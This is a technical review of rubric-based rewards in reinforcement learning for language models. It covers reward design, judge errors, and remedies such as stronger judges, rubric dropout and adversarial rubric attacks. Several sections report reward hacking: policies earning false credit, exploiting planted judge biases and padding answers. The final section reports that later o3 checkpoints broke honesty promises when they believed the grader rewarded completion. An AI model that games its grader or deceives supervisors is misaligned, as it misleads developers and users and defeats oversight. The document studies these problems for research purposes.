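The search results suggest that a finer reward is better. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, found the opposite when they trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. One example asks for five to eight hikes, ordered by duration, with specially formatted headings. A model fine-tuned on thousands of expert-written rubrics wrote the rubrics for training, and another fine-tuned model graded the outputs. The scores below are the percentage of test prompts on which the output met every expert-written criterion:

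| Reward used in training | Single complex request | Instructions from earlier turns | System prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| Share of criteria met | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |
| 1 for meeting every criterion, otherwise 0 | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |

The all-or-nothing reward had the advantage of matching the test, which also gives no partial credit. According to He and colleagues, partial credit may also add noise, because the judge makes mistakes on individual criteria. But partial credit gave the best result on instructions from earlier turns, while making the model worse than before at single requests. Repeated runs would show whether that pattern is real. A reward that averaged the two methods did no better than either, based on the 52.8 average of its three category scores. The paper prints that average as 55.7.

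Partial credit worked well as a reward in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026). The team, from Surge AI, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 900 tasks such as business writing and scheduling. Experts wrote 10 to 40 criteria for each task, and the reward was the share of criteria the model met. On held-out tasks, that share rose from 57.9% to 73.4%. A Qwen model about 60 times larger, without this training, met 73.9%.

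This small model would have learned very little from an all-or-nothing reward. If it met each of 19 criteria independently with probability 0.579, it would meet all of them in only about one output in 32,000. The true rate is higher because failures cluster. But even the best model on the public version of the benchmark in June 2026 fully passed only 40.4% of tasks. Maverick met every criterion on about half of the AdvancedIF prompts before training, so many of its groups probably contained both passes and failures.

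These results are consistent if the best number of reward levels depends on how often the model already succeeds. Partial credit helps a model that almost never meets every criterion, while a strict reward trains a stronger model to meet the last one or two criteria it still misses. A developer could start with partial credit and switch to a strict reward later, but neither team tried this.

### Writing criteria that can survive training

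Mehta and colleagues had their experts test each criterion on a judge model before it was used, because a single wrong verdict can reverse an advantage. The expert graded an answer by hand and checked that the judge's verdict matched, then edited the answer so that the correct verdict changed and checked that the judge's verdict changed too. One criterion required a poem to "avoid alliteration", and the judge counted the words "his heart" as alliteration. The expert fixed the criterion by defining alliteration as the repetition of stressed consonant sounds at the start of words.

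Mehta and colleagues also warn against splitting criteria too finely, because credit for fragments can reward a confidently wrong answer. They aim for the smallest meaningful unit. If the bakery rubric gave separate points for stating next year's cash flow, naming the formula and giving a value in dollars, a memo with the wrong denominator would still earn all of those points.

Their experts also wrote down what the user wanted, and why, before writing any criteria. In one example, a user fluently summarizes an economics article in Spanish and asks for help improving their Spanish. A rubric based only on the literal request would reward a list of beginner's vocabulary, and training on it would teach the model to ignore evidence that the user is advanced.

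### What carries over to other tasks

The Surge model trained only on single requests, but some of its largest gains came in longer conversations. On MultiChallenge, a benchmark of conversations with several turns, its success rate at retaining earlier instructions rose from 23.6% to 45.7%, and its overall score from 41.1% to 51.2%. Mehta and colleagues suggest that keeping track of many requirements is the same skill whether they arrive together or over several turns. The model's score on AdvancedIF also rose, from 28.2% to 36.6%, but this evidence is less independent because Surge supplied AdvancedIF's prompts and rubrics.

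Rubric rewards also improved a much larger model, GLM 4.6, which trained as an agent in CoreCraft, a simulated company. The model completed 36.8% of held-out tasks, up from 25.4%. On Toolathlon, which includes very different work such as managing servers and grading coursework, its score rose from 18.8% to 25.6%.

These improvements are too broad to come only from memorizing particular criteria. However, the instruction-following result comes from a single training run. Mehta and colleagues also did not train a comparison model on rubrics written by a model, so the study shows that expert rubrics can work as a reward, but not that they work better than these cheaper rubrics.

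Some kinds of criteria seem easier to learn than others. Rao and Callison-Burch trained another 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 320 of the AdvancedIF prompts, spending roughly $12 on the judge model. The model improved most on criteria about style, phrasing and format, and still missed some about content and facts. One likely reason is that GRPO can only reinforce what the policy sometimes writes, and a model will often put a heading in bold by chance but rarely guess a fact it doesn't know.

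The overall gain in that experiment was small. The average score on 81 validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, but the researchers used the same 81 prompts to pick the best of ten saved versions, which tends to overstate the gain. When a different judge model graded newly generated outputs, the gain was 0.023, which could be due to chance.

### Rubrics with and without a reference answer

Gunjal and colleagues give the clearest comparison of human and model-written rubrics in training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others, using the physicians' criteria. In the four versions below, a judge model gave each output an overall rating from 1 to 10, and the researchers varied the information behind that rating:

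| | No reference answer | With a reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rating without a rubric | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Rating guided by a model-written rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

In the bottom right cell, the model that wrote the rubric saw the reference answer, while the judge saw only the rubric. A reference answer alone added 7.8 points to the plain rating, and a rubric alone added 8.1. Together they added 12.0, less than the sum of the two, presumably because a good answer and a good rubric share much of the same information.

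Training on the physicians' rubrics gave 34.8%, and training on rubrics that a model wrote with reference answers gave 35.9%. The 1.1-point difference is too small to show that the model's rubrics were better. But the near tie is encouraging for model-written rubrics, because physicians also wrote the test criteria, which should have given the physicians' rubrics an advantage. The model still relied on expertise, since it worked from a good answer. A developer who has such answers may not need to pay experts again for the criteria.

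Which model wrote the rubrics mattered less. Without reference answers, rubrics from six different models led to scores between 31.1% and 34.2%. Rubrics from a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters did almost as well as those from one ten times larger (31.9% against 32.7%). With reference answers, o3-mini's rubrics led to a score of 35.9%, up from 32.4% without them.

Mehta and colleagues defend having humans write rubrics by citing a gap of about 27 percentage points in grading accuracy between human-written and model-written rubrics on *RubricBench*. The HealthBench scores instead measure what a model learned from the rubrics. A less accurate rubric can still teach much of the same behavior, as long as its errors do not consistently favor bad outputs.

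GPT-4o-mini both gave the rewards and graded the test, so some of the improvement may come from learning what that judge scores highly. GPT-4o-mini also rewarded the policy trained on plain ratings, which makes the comparison fairer, but that policy's reward resembled the test less. A separate science experiment reduces this concern because it tested models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice questions with known answers. Training with rubrics beat training with plain ratings on that test by up to 7% in relative terms.

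Gunjal and colleagues also compared the rubric-guided overall rating with a weighted sum of separate verdicts. The overall rating did somewhat better, and they suggest that fixed weights are brittle. Both methods beat the fixed list of general criteria mentioned earlier, which covered only whether an answer was correct, complete, concise and useful.

### Why the weights may matter so little

Experts spend time deciding how many points each criterion deserves, but Gunjal and colleagues found little benefit from that work in training:

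| Rubric used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Full rubric, with importance labels | 37.2% |
| Importance labels removed | 38.8% |
| Criteria about common mistakes removed | 37.2% |
| Essential criteria only | 34.9% |

Part of the explanation may lie in how GRPO uses differences. If the reward is a weighted sum and an output meets each criterion independently, criterion i contributes

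wᵢ² × pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)

to the variance of the points, where wᵢ is its weight and pᵢ is the share of outputs that meet it. A criterion with a weight of 5 that 98% of outputs meet contributes 0.49. A criterion with a weight of 2 that half of the outputs meet contributes 1.0, so it has more influence on training despite its lower weight. Weights matter mainly among criteria that the policy sometimes meets and sometimes misses. The experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* fits this account, since changing the weights there did not help either.

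The result for common mistakes is weaker evidence against absence criteria and penalties. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that the model wrote poor criteria for common mistakes, because predicting where an answer will go wrong takes experience. Some of these criteria were also confusingly worded. The paper says that they describe good behavior and add to the score when met, but a sample criterion describes the mistake itself ("Does not mention the risks" of overcorrecting a patient's acidity). A judge that took the criterion and the scoring rule literally would reward an answer for leaving out the risks.

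Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score by 2.3 points. Minor criteria can distinguish between outputs that all meet the essential ones, so the policy still has something to learn from.

### Telling excellent outputs from good ones

That matters more as the policy improves. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, use a known result about training with a KL penalty. The best policy for a given reward satisfies

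new probability of an output ∝ old probability × e^(reward ÷ β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, an output with a reward of 1.0 gains 2.7 times as much probability as one with 0.9, and 148 times as much as one with 0.5. If the original outputs have rewards spread evenly from 0 to 1, then after ideal training about 63% of outputs come from the tenth that the reward ranks highest. Less than 1% come from the lower half.

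A reward that ranks mediocre outputs at the top therefore ruins the result, but confusing bad outputs with terrible ones does little harm. Zhang and colleagues calculated that, under moderate training, a reward that ranks the top 10% of outputs correctly is enough to come close to the best possible policy, even if it gets the rest wrong.

Their method looks for criteria that separate strong answers. GPT-4.1 writes a first rubric from the prompt, then receives the two highest-scoring answers from a pool and adds criteria for the differences between them. The researchers then used the rubrics to train Qwen3-8B-Base, and tested it on the experts' criteria in PRBench and HealthBench:

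| Rubric used in training | Finance score | Health score |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.174 | 0.172 |
| Written from the prompt alone | 0.269 | 0.300 |
| Refined with one pair of good answers | 0.269 | 0.291 |
| Refined with one pair of excellent answers | 0.284 | 0.316 |
| Refined with four pairs of excellent answers | 0.296 | 0.335 |
| Refined with four varied pairs of excellent answers | 0.302 | 0.351 |

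About three-quarters of the gain in finance came from the first rubric. Refining it added the rest, but only when the answers used for refinement were excellent. The "good" answers, which came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, did not help. This supports showing strong outputs to the people who write rubrics, despite the risk that they will copy one answer's particular features into the rubric. Showing them varied answers reduces that risk.

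The researchers also report that in finance, the trained model's win rate against a stronger Qwen model rose from 37.2% with the first rubric to 49.6% with the most refined one. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and chose the winners, so these win rates are less convincing than the scores on experts' criteria.

*Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has the judge compare two outputs on each criterion instead of scoring them separately. The judge writes criteria based on the differences between the two outputs and gives each criterion a verdict from −2 (much worse) to +2 (much better). A program then takes the weighted average of the verdicts. To limit the number of comparisons, the method picks one output in a group at random and compares it with each of the others. For a group of eight, this takes seven comparisons instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair.

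Jia and colleagues argue that scores given to each output separately are hard to keep consistent across prompts, and that yes-or-no criteria leave good outputs tied. The second argument is stronger, because GRPO already ignores differences between prompts. Their system, which compares outputs in pairs, improved training more than an ordinary reward model did, but that result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the pairwise verdicts and how much from the explicit criteria.

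### Changing the rubric during training

A criterion provides no training signal once every output meets it, so a fixed rubric becomes less useful as training continues. Fan and Yoon therefore update theirs between stages of training. Their method raises the weights of the kinds of criteria the policy fails most often, but never lets a minor criterion outweigh an essential one of the same kind. A model also rewords unclear criteria. For instance, "considers the patient's location" could become "asks for the patient's location", so that a general remark about regional differences no longer earns credit. The method keeps a new wording only if it improves agreement with reference verdicts and preserves the original requirement.

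They tested versions of the method on difficult medical conversations and dental X-rays:

| Rubric | HealthBench-Hard, accuracy | MMOral-OPG, dental X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 8.83 | 20.59 |
| Initial rubric throughout | 9.85 | 21.95 |
| Final rubric from the start | 9.04 | 21.78 |
| Rubric updated during training | 13.02 | 26.35 |

The final rubric did no better than the initial one when the policy trained on it from the start. The benefit apparently came from changing the rubric as the policy's mistakes changed, rather than from better final criteria. This fits how GRPO works, because a criterion that separates a model's outputs later in training may be one that every output fails early on. Each result comes from a single training run, so the small differences among the first three rows may be chance. The updated rubric, however, leads by at least three points on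 both tests.

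## How do models exploit a rubric, and what reduces it?

During training, a model's rubric score can keep rising while the quality it was meant to measure stays flat or gets worse. Researchers call this reward hacking. It doesn't require any intent to deceive, because training reinforces whatever earns points.

Suppose the bakery rubric asks for an effect of the owner's departure. A memo says only that the owner has run the bakery for 30 years, and the judge model wrongly marks the criterion as met. A more accurate judge would prevent this error without any change to the rubric. Another memo meets every criterion but buries the value under four pages of general business advice, some of it false. Even a perfect judge would give this memo full marks unless the rubric were changed to penalize padding and bad advice.

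Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI separated these two failures in a May 2026 study. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on about 12,500 medical prompts and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each field, they used GPT-4o-mini as the judge in one run and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in another, and kept everything else the same. Three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded some of the outputs on the same criteria, but their grades were not used in training.

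### Credit that stronger judges reject

Every 25 training steps, the researchers picked out the criteria that the training judge now marked as met but had marked as not met at the previous check. They then calculated

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three stronger judges reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria.

If the bakery policy gains credit for criteria worth 10 points and all three judges reject 4 of those points, the rate is 40%.

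| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept climbing while the score from the stronger judges leveled off. In medicine, the score the stronger judges gave rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250, then slipped to 0.360 by step 450. The policy therefore improved at first, and its later reward gains were mostly false credit. The exploitation rate rose by the same amount, about 25 points, in models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the problem is not limited to small models.

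The rate describes only new credit. Once a policy has learned most of what it can, it makes fewer real improvements, so mistakes make up a larger share of new credit even if their number stays the same. This may explain some of the rise. HealthBench scores are more direct evidence of harm. With the weak judge, they rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong judge, they ended at 0.316.

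The three stronger judges also make mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues compared them with medical and science experts on about 3,000 verdicts in each field. The three judges had macro-F1 scores of 79 to 81 out of 100. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored 80, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. Since the strong training judge matched the experts about as well as the three judges that checked it, some of the credit they rejected may have been correct. But the rate excludes every case in which the three judges disagreed, and some of those were probably errors too.

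### Three kinds of judge error

GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence explanation of each of 53,447 false credits, and a smaller model sorted the explanations. They fell into three groups of similar size, which the bakery memo can illustrate:

| Error by the judge | Share | What it would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a requirement as the whole | 36.0% | The criterion asks for recalculations with a different growth rate and a different required return, and the memo changes only the growth rate |
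| Treats something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The criterion asks the memo to say that customers may leave with the owner, and the memo says only that the owner knows most of them by name |
| Accepts a loose match as an exact one | 29.4% | The criterion asks for the value at 3% growth, and the memo says that the value depends on growth |

As a judge, GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as much false credit as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of errors was almost the same for both and barely changed during training. The policy seems to have produced more of the kinds of output that already received false credit, without finding new exploits. The most common specific error, at 32.9%, was giving credit when only half of a two-part requirement was met, so splitting such criteria is an easy precaution.

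A real judge has many biases, which makes it hard to show that a policy exploits any particular one. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) solved this by planting biases themselves, adding a bonus to the judge's normal score whenever an output had a chosen feature: certain words, a certain format, a blessing, or self-praise. Nobody told the policy about the bonus. It learned to exploit the bias in six of eight experiments, which covered four biases on two sets of tasks.

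The policy began exploiting a bias sooner when the favored feature already tended to appear in good outputs. In instruction-following tasks, it began to exploit the favored words at about step 116 and self-praise at about step 478. Ordinary rubric training raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. These results are good causal evidence that a policy can discover a judge's bias by trial and error, although a real bias may be less consistent than a planted one and therefore harder to find.

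### What the medical rubrics left out

The strong judge prevented most of the false credit in the Scale AI study, but the model it trained still got worse by one measure. The three stronger judges compared the trained and untrained models' answers to 500 medical prompts. When they used the rubrics, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Their average ratings without a rubric, from 1 to 7, were:

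| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The answers had almost tripled in length, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happened because of what the rubrics reward. They had a model classify 12,956 criteria and found that presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was in safety disclaimers, which a model can often provide by adding a stock sentence.

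The imbalance arises because an expert can list the facts that a good answer should contain, but not every way in which an answer might mislead or ramble. The RIFT taxonomy lists this problem as missing criteria. Training makes it worse because the policy gets thousands of chances to find what the rubric omits.

### How far to trust the explanation

This link between presence criteria and worse answers is only a correlation. The researchers did not train another model on rubrics with a different balance, so they cannot say that the imbalance caused the decline. Among versions of the same model answering the same prompts, those that met more presence criteria also wrote longer answers (a correlation of 0.525) and made more false claims (0.204). Meeting more absence criteria had no association with length. The proportion of claims that were false was unrelated to the number of presence criteria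 met, which suggests that answers contained more errors mainly because they contained more claims.

On HealthBench prompts, where absence criteria make up 22.5% of the weight, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. Mahmoud and colleagues consider this consistent with their explanation. But the model had trained on the same lopsided rubrics in both cases, and the judges did not see HealthBench's criteria, so the smaller decline is weak evidence about the effect of a better balance.

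All the judges in the comparison were models, and no doctor compared the answers. The same three models graded with and without rubrics, so the reversal can't come from different judges having different tastes. But the instructions for grading without a rubric told them to rate conciseness and relevance, and to rank a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. A doctor might care less about padding and more about a missing warning. The study shows that the rubric score and another reasonable measure of quality moved in opposite directions, but not that patients would be better off with the untrained model.

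*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows how much can depend on the judge. After similar training of Qwen3-4B in four areas, two judge models compared answers without a rubric:

| Area | DeepSeek V4 Pro preferred the untrained model | GPT-5.6 Luna preferred the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

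Both judges preferred the untrained model in medicine, as in the Scale AI study. They had opposite preferences in science. In writing, both preferred the trained model by a wide margin, so rubric training evidently doesn't harm every kind of task.

A rival explanation in that paper for the decline in medicine is that a weighted sum lets easy points make up for a serious failure. Besides the grouping experiment described earlier, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, whereas deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, no more than a harmless rewording did. An answer could therefore omit the key decision, mention one more term and still receive a higher reward. Length alone did not explain the decline, because a policy trained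 to write answers 42% shorter did about as badly on the physicians' criteria.

The two explanations are compatible, because presence criteria offer easy points and adding up the scores lets those points replace ones that are harder to earn. The editing experiment is the stronger evidence because it changed one thing at a time.

### Rubrics that demand an impossible answer

Some rubrics even reward a claim that no honest answer could make. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, September 2026) is a benchmark that collects 169 tasks asking for a conclusion the supplied documents can't support. One task demands a single percentage for the probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents report no trials of preventing infection and give no such probability. A rubric written by a Claude Sonnet model still gave "0.0%" full marks on one criterion, as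 if a lack of trials proved a lack of effect. An answer of 0.0% scored 100, while an honest answer that said the documents give no basis for a figure scored 36.

The researchers tested rubrics from 11 models as follows:

1. A model writes a rubric from the task and the documents.
2. Claude Opus 5 reads the rubric and writes an answer intended to score as high as possible.
3. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores that answer and an honest one against the rubric.
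4. Opus 5 checks the high-scoring answer against a certificate, which lists what an honest answer may and may not claim.

A rubric counts as exploited if an answer that violates the certificate scores at least as high as the honest one. On 150 tasks, this happened to 8% of the rubrics written by Opus 5 and 26% of those by GPT-5.4-mini, with the other models in between. On 45 harder tasks, chosen because rubrics from at least two of three models had already failed on them, the range was 36% to 98%. Telling the rubric writer to reward faithful use of the evidence only partly reduced exploitation on the harder tasks, from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5.

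None of the 45 rubrics based on the certificates failed, which shows that a rubric can resist these attacks. But the writer of these rubrics had the same answer key as the final check, which rubric writers don't usually have.

The rates also depend heavily on which model does the final check. Qin and colleagues had three models check the same 45 answers, with the same rubrics and scores. The share of rubrics judged to have been exploited was 33.3% with Opus 5, 66.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 75.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The main results use Opus 5, which gave the lowest rate, so they may be too low. Nobody has established which checker is right. The attacker could also read the rubric, whereas a model in training has to discover the flaw through rewards.

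A rubric author can reduce this risk by deciding in advance what an honest output should say when the evidence is insufficient. If the bakery task left out the cash flow, for example, the rubric should give credit for pointing this out and none for a confident value. The paper also includes 48 answerable tasks, because a rubric that rewarded every refusal would be just as bad.

### Improving the judge

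Using a stronger judge is the remedy with the clearest results. In the Scale AI study, training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge lowered the model's overall rating, given without a rubric, by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science, while training with GPT-OSS-120B lowered it by 0.95 and 0.31. The stronger judge is worth using if a developer can afford it, but even with it the model was rated lower after training than before.

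Another option is to give the judge less to decide. Yu and colleagues have a language model copy a value out of the output without seeing the correct one, and a program compares the two. For the faulty bakery memo, the model would copy out "$20.4 million" and the program would reject it. The judge model handles only criteria that a program can't check. For tasks with images, the judge doesn't see the image, so it can't fill in an answer that the output never gave. In the researchers' audits, these measures reduced the false credit that a policy could exploit. The full system also beat training on verifiable rewards alone by 0.8 to 1.7 points across 15 benchmarks, though some of that gain may come from having more criteria.

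*RAR²* (2026), from Tencent's Hunyuan team, deals with inconsistent verdicts. The judge grades each output several times on every criterion, and the method averages the verdicts. It drops a criterion from the reward for that prompt if the differences between outputs are probably smaller than the noise left after averaging. During training on HealthBench, the judge's verdicts were unstable on more than 40% of the criteria. Dropping unreliable criteria raised Qwen3-4B's score on new HealthBench prompts from 46.2 to 49.7. The comparison model also had several verdicts per criterion, so the gain did not come from averaging alone.

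However, if a judge always accepts responses that meet only half of a two-part requirement, the criterion will pass this test and the policy will learn to do only half the work. The team also tried making the judge always choose the most probable next word, which made its verdicts more stable but reduced its agreement with experts by more than 15%.

### Penalties, and attacks before training

There is little evidence that adding more absence criteria corrects the imbalance. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest it as a next step but did not test it. The closest test is in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, where each group of criteria ends with a failure clause, a condition such as delaying urgent care that cancels the group's points. Before training, recommending a needless high-risk test raised an answer's score by 0.3 points under the ordinary rubric and lowered it by 5.8 under the rubric with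 failure clauses. But after training, removing the clauses lowered the score on the physicians' criteria only from 36.8 to 34.5, a difference within the variation between runs. Too many absence criteria can also reward an empty answer, as with the blank page that scored 25% on the bakery rubric.

Rubric writers can instead look for gaps by attacking the rubric before training. FrontierCode uses manual attacks, and *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates them. One model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. If a separate judge confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric, and the attacks continue for up to seven rounds. One rubric checked only that an answer named Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also placed Paris in Asia got full marks. The revised rubric also checks the location.

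The researchers measured the benefit by counting how often a rubric gave the better of two answers the higher score. Accuracy rose from 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote directly to 77.1% after the attacks. The best competing method reached 74.0%, and improving a rubric with ordinary answers instead of deliberate attacks reached 72.8%. Models trained on the rubrics improved by the attacks also had the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons. These results support the method, but they don't measure how often a policy exploits a rubric in training.

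### Stopping early or hiding some criteria

If outputs improve and then decline, a developer could simply stop at the peak. The difficulty is finding it, because the training reward keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge. The policy writes ten outputs per prompt with the rubric in view, and the researchers calculate

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it.

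The gap is zero or negative on average. As it approaches zero, the policy's ordinary outputs become more like those it writes when it can see the criteria. Across four runs, the gap correlated with the stronger judges' score at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other.

The benefit was small in these runs. Across three model sizes, stopping at the peak of the gap lost at most 0.13% of the stronger judges' score, while choosing the version with the highest training reward lost 0.45% to 1.81%. The signal also doesn't reveal missing criteria, since it only measures how well the policy has learned the rubric. With the strong judge, it kept improving almost until the end of training, although judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model. In other cases there may be no good time to stop. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the score on the physicians' criteria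 fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 steps.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, try to slow the decline instead. At every training step, they leave a random part of each rubric out of the reward. All outputs for the same prompt are graded on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. When a criterion is left out, a memo that beat the others only because a stock phrase met that criterion loses its advantage, while a memo that is better on many criteria keeps most of its advantage.

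Dropping criteria at random is less effective when some of them overlap. If two criteria reward the same thing and the method drops each one half of the time, both disappear only a quarter of the time. Dropping similar criteria together improved the results further.

They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, while the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded its outputs on other benchmarks:

| | Medicine | Science |
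|---|---|---|
| No dropout, best score during training | 31.2 | 67.5 |
| No dropout, average late in training | 28.2 | 50.4 |
| 30% of criteria dropped, average late in training | 29.2 | 56.8 |
| 50% of criteria dropped, average late in training | 30.1 | 57.4 |

Dropout reduced the late decline but did not stop it. In science, the best dropout run fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given a better model than either dropout run produced late in training, so dropout is most useful to a developer who can't tell where the peak is. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none. Each result comes from one training run. Claude also graded with rubrics, so the experiment doesn't show whether dropout helps with qualities that the rubric omits.

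The researchers also tested POW3R, which does almost the opposite: it gives more weight to the criteria that best separate the current outputs. It scored 27.0 in medicine, below the 28.2 for ordinary training. In *RAR²*, POW3R did better than ordinary training, but that study used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge and tested on prompts similar to the training ones. Concentrating on a few criteria may therefore help when the judge is accurate and hurt when it isn't, although nobody has compared the two judges directly.

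### Revising the rubric during training

Revising the rubric during training, as Fan and Yoon did to keep it informative, can also block shortcuts that nobody foresaw. *AMARIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier approaches. Online Rubrics Elicitation revises the rubric by comparing the current policy's outputs with reference outputs. DR Tulu, a method for training research agents, keeps the criteria that best distinguish the current outputs. Both can respond to a new shortcut while it is still spreading, but they rely on recent outputs, so they may undo a correction that solved an earlier problem.

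AMARIS adds a memory to the rubric revision process. A model checks each output for signs of reward hacking and flaws in the rubric, and AMARIS stores the model's reports along with every change to the criteria. Before the next revision, GPT-5.1 looks up similar problems from earlier in training. It can then tighten a criterion that the policy is exploiting, raise the standard where the policy has mastered the easy requirements, or leave the rubric unchanged.

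| Rubric used to train Qwen2.5-7B | GPQA-Diamond (science) | HealthBench (medicine) |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 35.0 | 22.7 |
| Fixed rubrics from Gunjal and colleagues | 37.6 | 31.2 |
| Best competing method | 38.8 | 33.0 |
| AMARIS, with a separate rubric for each prompt | 41.6 | 36.0 |

The science result is especially useful because GPQA-Diamond doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. But it comes from only one training run, and the model that examined the outputs also had access to correct answers where they were available, so some of the gain may come from those answers rather than from the revisions. The benchmark scores also don't show whether the policy exploited its rubric less. The model that rewrites the criteria may also miss the same problems as the judge, leaving the same gap in the rubric after each revision.

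### When a model learns to side with its grader

So far, the policy has learned particular habits that happen to earn points. It could also learn a more general strategy of working out what its grader will reward and doing that. Such a model would be hard to recognize, because it behaves just like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards what users and developers want.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to tell the two apart. They took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. The researchers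 then gave each copy coding tasks in which it had to either keep a promise of honesty to a supervisor or break it to complete the task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded. The documents had to give the grader and the leadership conflicting preferences, because a model that reads only about the grader's preferences might assume that everyone else shares them.

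Tests with harmless choices of coding style gave similar results. As training went on, o3 increasingly followed the grader's preference over that of users or leadership, while its choices between other authorities changed little. Learning to cheat seems to strengthen this tendency. In a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests, the average shift toward the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model.

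The documents described an automated code grader, not a judge model with a rubric, so it is an open question whether rubric training has the same effect. If it does, a policy that had learned to predict its grader would avoid inventing facts wherever it predicted a criterion against them. Even with a much better rubric, a high score would not show what the policy does when it predicts no check.
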